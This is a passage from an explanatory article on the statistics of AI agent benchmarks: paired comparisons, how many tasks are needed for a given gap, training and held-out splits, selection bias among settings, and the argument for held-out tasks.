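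For example, Wang uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis couldn't distinguish them. In a paired analysis, the gap was 1.7 standard errors (*p* = 0.09). Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors (*p* = 0.0005).

The rule of thumb is less reliable for small agent benchmarks. For 35 tasks and a success rate of 14%, it implies that a gap of 11.5 points, or about four tasks, would be significant, but under the exact test the gap must be at least six tasks. Wang uses the normal approximation only for more than about 100 questions. Agents with very different control programs may also disagree more than models trained on similar data, and Wang didn't correct for related questions.

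When agents solve some tasks and fail others, comparing their success rates requires the same statistics as any other benchmark, even if the tasks are very hard. Some researchers might argue that a small test of very hard tasks is enough, since nobody solves them by guessing. Wang agrees for an extreme case, in which a model would prove its ability with a sample of one by solving an important open problem.

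### Comparing agents before every task has run

Running every task is expensive, so researchers may want to stop once it is clear which agent is better. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to test how early they could stop. For each pair of agents, a program revealed the results in hundreds or thousands of different orders. At each point, it reported that one agent was better by the required margin, that it wasn't, or that the comparison was unresolved.

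Huang considers a share of the tasks sufficient if it meets four targets. The program may reach the wrong conclusion on at most 5% of true leads and at most 5% of false leads. It may reach a conclusion without covering every group of tasks in at most 5% of replays, and at most 25% of comparisons may remain unresolved. The groups are software repositories in SWE-bench, difficulty levels within each part of AppWorld, and domains such as airlines and retail in tau-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a user.

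| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed for any lead | For a lead over 5 points | For a lead over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | not reached by 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Lite, the program made few wrong decisions after a quarter of the tasks, but it left 56% of comparisons unresolved. After 95% of the tasks, 27% were still unresolved. One reason is that the program resamples the tasks used so far as though they came from an unlimited supply, so it leaves close pairs unresolved even when only 15 tasks remain.

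SWE-bench Verified may need more tasks than AppWorld because the tasks must cover every repository in proportion. Closer agent scores are a less likely explanation, since about 70% of agent pairs differ by more than 10 points on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, relaxing the proportionality requirement by one task per repository made 75% of the tasks enough to detect any lead.

These percentages depend on Huang's targets as well as on the benchmarks, so they aren't general rules. The tau-bench figure comes from only four agents. Replacing the program's usual rule with the exact McNemar test raised the shares needed for any lead to 25% on AppWorld, 35% on tau-bench and 95% on SWE-bench Verified.

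The order of the tasks also matters. When Huang's program ran the cheapest quarter of the tau-bench tasks first, it used only 11.5% of the full cost but never covered the domains properly. It also missed four of the five cases where one agent led another by more than 5 points.

The replays show only how well part of a benchmark predicts the result of the whole. Anyone planning a held-out set has to work out separately whether the whole benchmark has enough tasks to predict which agent would do better on new tasks.

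### From the smallest gap that matters to the number of tasks

To plan the number of tasks, researchers first choose the smallest difference in success rate that would change their decision. If a more expensive agent is worth using only when it solves at least ten more tasks in a hundred, the test should have enough tasks to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. Jarmak advises writing this difference down before the test, so that researchers can't redefine success after seeing the result.

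A significant result requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly that size, the observed gap will fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. This chance is called the *power* of the test. If *v* is the variance of the difference on one task and *δ* is the smallest gap that matters, the number of tasks needed is:

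*n* = 7.85 × *v*/*δ*²

The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded value of 2.8. The variance term *v* equals the share of tasks on which the agents differ minus *δ*², and a pilot test can estimate it. Without a pilot, planners can use *p*(1 − *p*) for *v*, following Wang's rule.

| Smallest gap that matters | Tasks needed near 50% success | Tasks needed near 14% success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 24 |
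| 15 points | 88 | 42 |
| 10 points | 197 | 95 |
| 5 points | 785 | 378 |
| 3 points | 2,181 | 1,051 |

The formula's task counts are too low when they are under about 100, because the exact test is stricter. For example, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a 24-point gap on 35 tasks, but the exact test has only about a 68% chance.

Miller uses the same method to calculate that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, which is why he recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. He assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. These assumptions give a paired variance of 1/12, but he mistakenly uses 1/9. Correcting this lowers the requirement to 727 questions. He also leaves out random variation in a model's answers to the same question, so an agent attempting each task once would need more tasks.

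In another of Miller's examples, the number of questions is fixed at 198. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected variance.

A comparison on too few tasks will miss most real improvements and exaggerate those it detects. Suppose one agent is truly 5 points better than another and researchers compare them on 35 tasks. The result is significant only if the measured gap is at least 17 points, so any significant improvement they report will be more than three times the true one.

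In Jarmak's example, two configurations of an agent attempted five coding tasks scored from 0 to 1. One led the other by 0.054 on average, entirely because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three more runs of each configuration, the average lead was 0.0035, and the two scored the same on that task every time. The original lead came from one unusually bad attempt by the trailing configuration.

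### How many tasks the training set can take

Once researchers know how many held-out tasks they need, they can use the rest for training. This is more useful than choosing a ratio first, because the same ratio has very different effects on small and large pools. The next table compares a 30/70 split with a 70/30 split for agents that solve about half of the tasks.

| Pool | Training | Held out | Smallest gap that could be significant | Gap with about 80% power in the exact test |
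|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 35 | 17 points | about 27 points |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 40 points | over 40 points |
| 400 | 120 | 280 | 2.1 points | about 9 points |
| 400 | 280 | 120 | 5 points | about 14 points |

Moving from a 30/70 to a 70/30 split makes the standard error about 53% larger in both pools. The test can still detect moderate differences in the pool of 400, but only very large ones in the pool of 50. For comparing agents on the smaller pool, 30/70 is therefore clearly better, though even 35 held-out tasks aren't many.

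An agent may learn more from a larger training set. Going from 15 to 35 training tasks could make a real difference to an agent that has seen only a few kinds of problem, but a test with 15 held-out tasks would probably not detect the improvement. On Finance-Agent, Spec-Cyc's average rose from 14.3% to 17.1%, or from five questions to six, with summaries from 15 training questions. That difference is too small to show whether the summaries helped, and a 70/30 split would have made the experiment even less informative.

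Researchers with 400 tasks need to hold out about 200 if a 10-point gap matters and success is near 50%, which leaves 200 for training. To check whether all 200 training tasks are useful, they can build agents from 50, 100 and 200 of them and compare the agents on a part of the training set that was set aside. If success stops rising after 100, the other 100 are more useful in the held-out set.

With 50 tasks, no split can detect a 10-point gap reliably. Researchers could use training tasks from another source and test on all 50, or use cross-validation. Otherwise they can present the comparison as exploratory and give the interval for the gap. They shouldn't treat a non-significant result as evidence that the agents are equally good.

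### Picking the best of several settings

Researchers usually compare more than two versions of an agent. They may try ten prompts, tool-call limits or memory settings and report the one with the highest success rate. Suppose that all ten have a true success rate of 14% and each is tested on 35 tasks. The standard deviation of each result is 5.9 points, and the best of ten independent results averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. The winner would therefore score about 23% on average, which is 9 points too high because of luck alone.

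The gain is smaller if all ten settings face the same tasks, because they share some of their luck. Wang's rule of thumb implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their results, which reduces the gain to about 6 points. That is still larger than the 4.7 points between the best and worst methods on Finance-Agent. (Choosing the best of several split seeds causes the same problem.)

One remedy is to correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by that number. If ten settings are each compared with one baseline, each comparison needs a *p*-value below 0.005. This requires the setting and the baseline to differ on at least nine tasks, all in the same direction, which is a gap of 26 percentage points on 35 tasks. Gharzeddine and Saab compare four methods, which form six pairs, so the threshold is 0.0083. The *p*-value for Spec-Cyc's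 lead over ReAct on ALFWorld is below this even if the tasks the two methods solved overlap as little as possible.

The correction makes researchers less likely to declare a lucky setting better than the baseline. But the winning setting's measured success rate is still too high, because they chose the setting for its high rate. To estimate that rate fairly, they need tasks that they didn't use to choose the setting.

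Researchers can choose the setting on a validation set, then freeze it and test it once on the held-out tasks. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure. Its program searches for simulated-user behaviours that make an agent fail without making the task impossible. The program generates behaviours using one set of tasks, selects the most damaging on a second set, and fixes that choice before using a third.

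Measuring the damage on the second set, which was used to select the behaviours, would have exaggerated it, because a behaviour might have been selected partly because the agent's attempts were unlucky. On the third set, the selected behaviours still lowered GPT-5.4's success rate in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 points. These drops may be imprecise, but selection didn't inflate them, because Xie and colleagues didn't use results on those tasks to choose the behaviours.

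A pool of 50 tasks might be split into 15 for training, 15 for validation and 20 held out. With a success rate of 14%, results on 15 validation tasks have a standard deviation of 9 points, so the choice between similar settings would be close to random. The held-out tasks would still give a fair but imprecise estimate for the chosen setting. Trying fewer settings, or choosing one in advance based on earlier work, would free the validation tasks for training or testing.

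The final test also has to come after the researchers have finished choosing settings, so a paper should state how many settings they tried and how often they used the held-out tasks.

### The argument for held-out tasks in agent research

In 2024, many agent benchmarks had no held-out tasks. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) examined 17 agent benchmarks and argued that the lack of held-out tasks was a more serious problem than test questions leaking into a language model's training data. Developers can program knowledge of particular tasks directly into an agent, and if a benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, a table of stored answers could in principle score 100%.

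They also argued that the held-out tasks should differ more from the training tasks when the agent is meant to be more general.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that did so or planned to |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
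| Any task in a field, such as web browsing | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks met this standard, and seven had neither a held-out set nor a stated plan to add one. Kapoor and colleagues sometimes had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be, so the exact counts are debatable.

Their main example was STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, with a success rate of 35.8%. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's specific tasks. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for instance, the agent added a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that this suited the developers' aim of handling tasks known in advance, but objected that readers could take the score as a measure of how well the agent would browse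 the web in general.

They also reran several agents five times each, and many of the published success rates were higher than the best of the five runs. Reporting a lucky run would produce this pattern, but so would scoring mistakes, and they found some of those too.

Later work supports the case for held-out tasks. In SkillGLoW, the agent's procedures helped much less on new software-repair tasks than on the tasks they came from. EnvHarness tests its agents on new WebArena tasks, but these use the same websites as the training tasks. By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, a claim about web browsing in general would require a test on websites the agent had never used.
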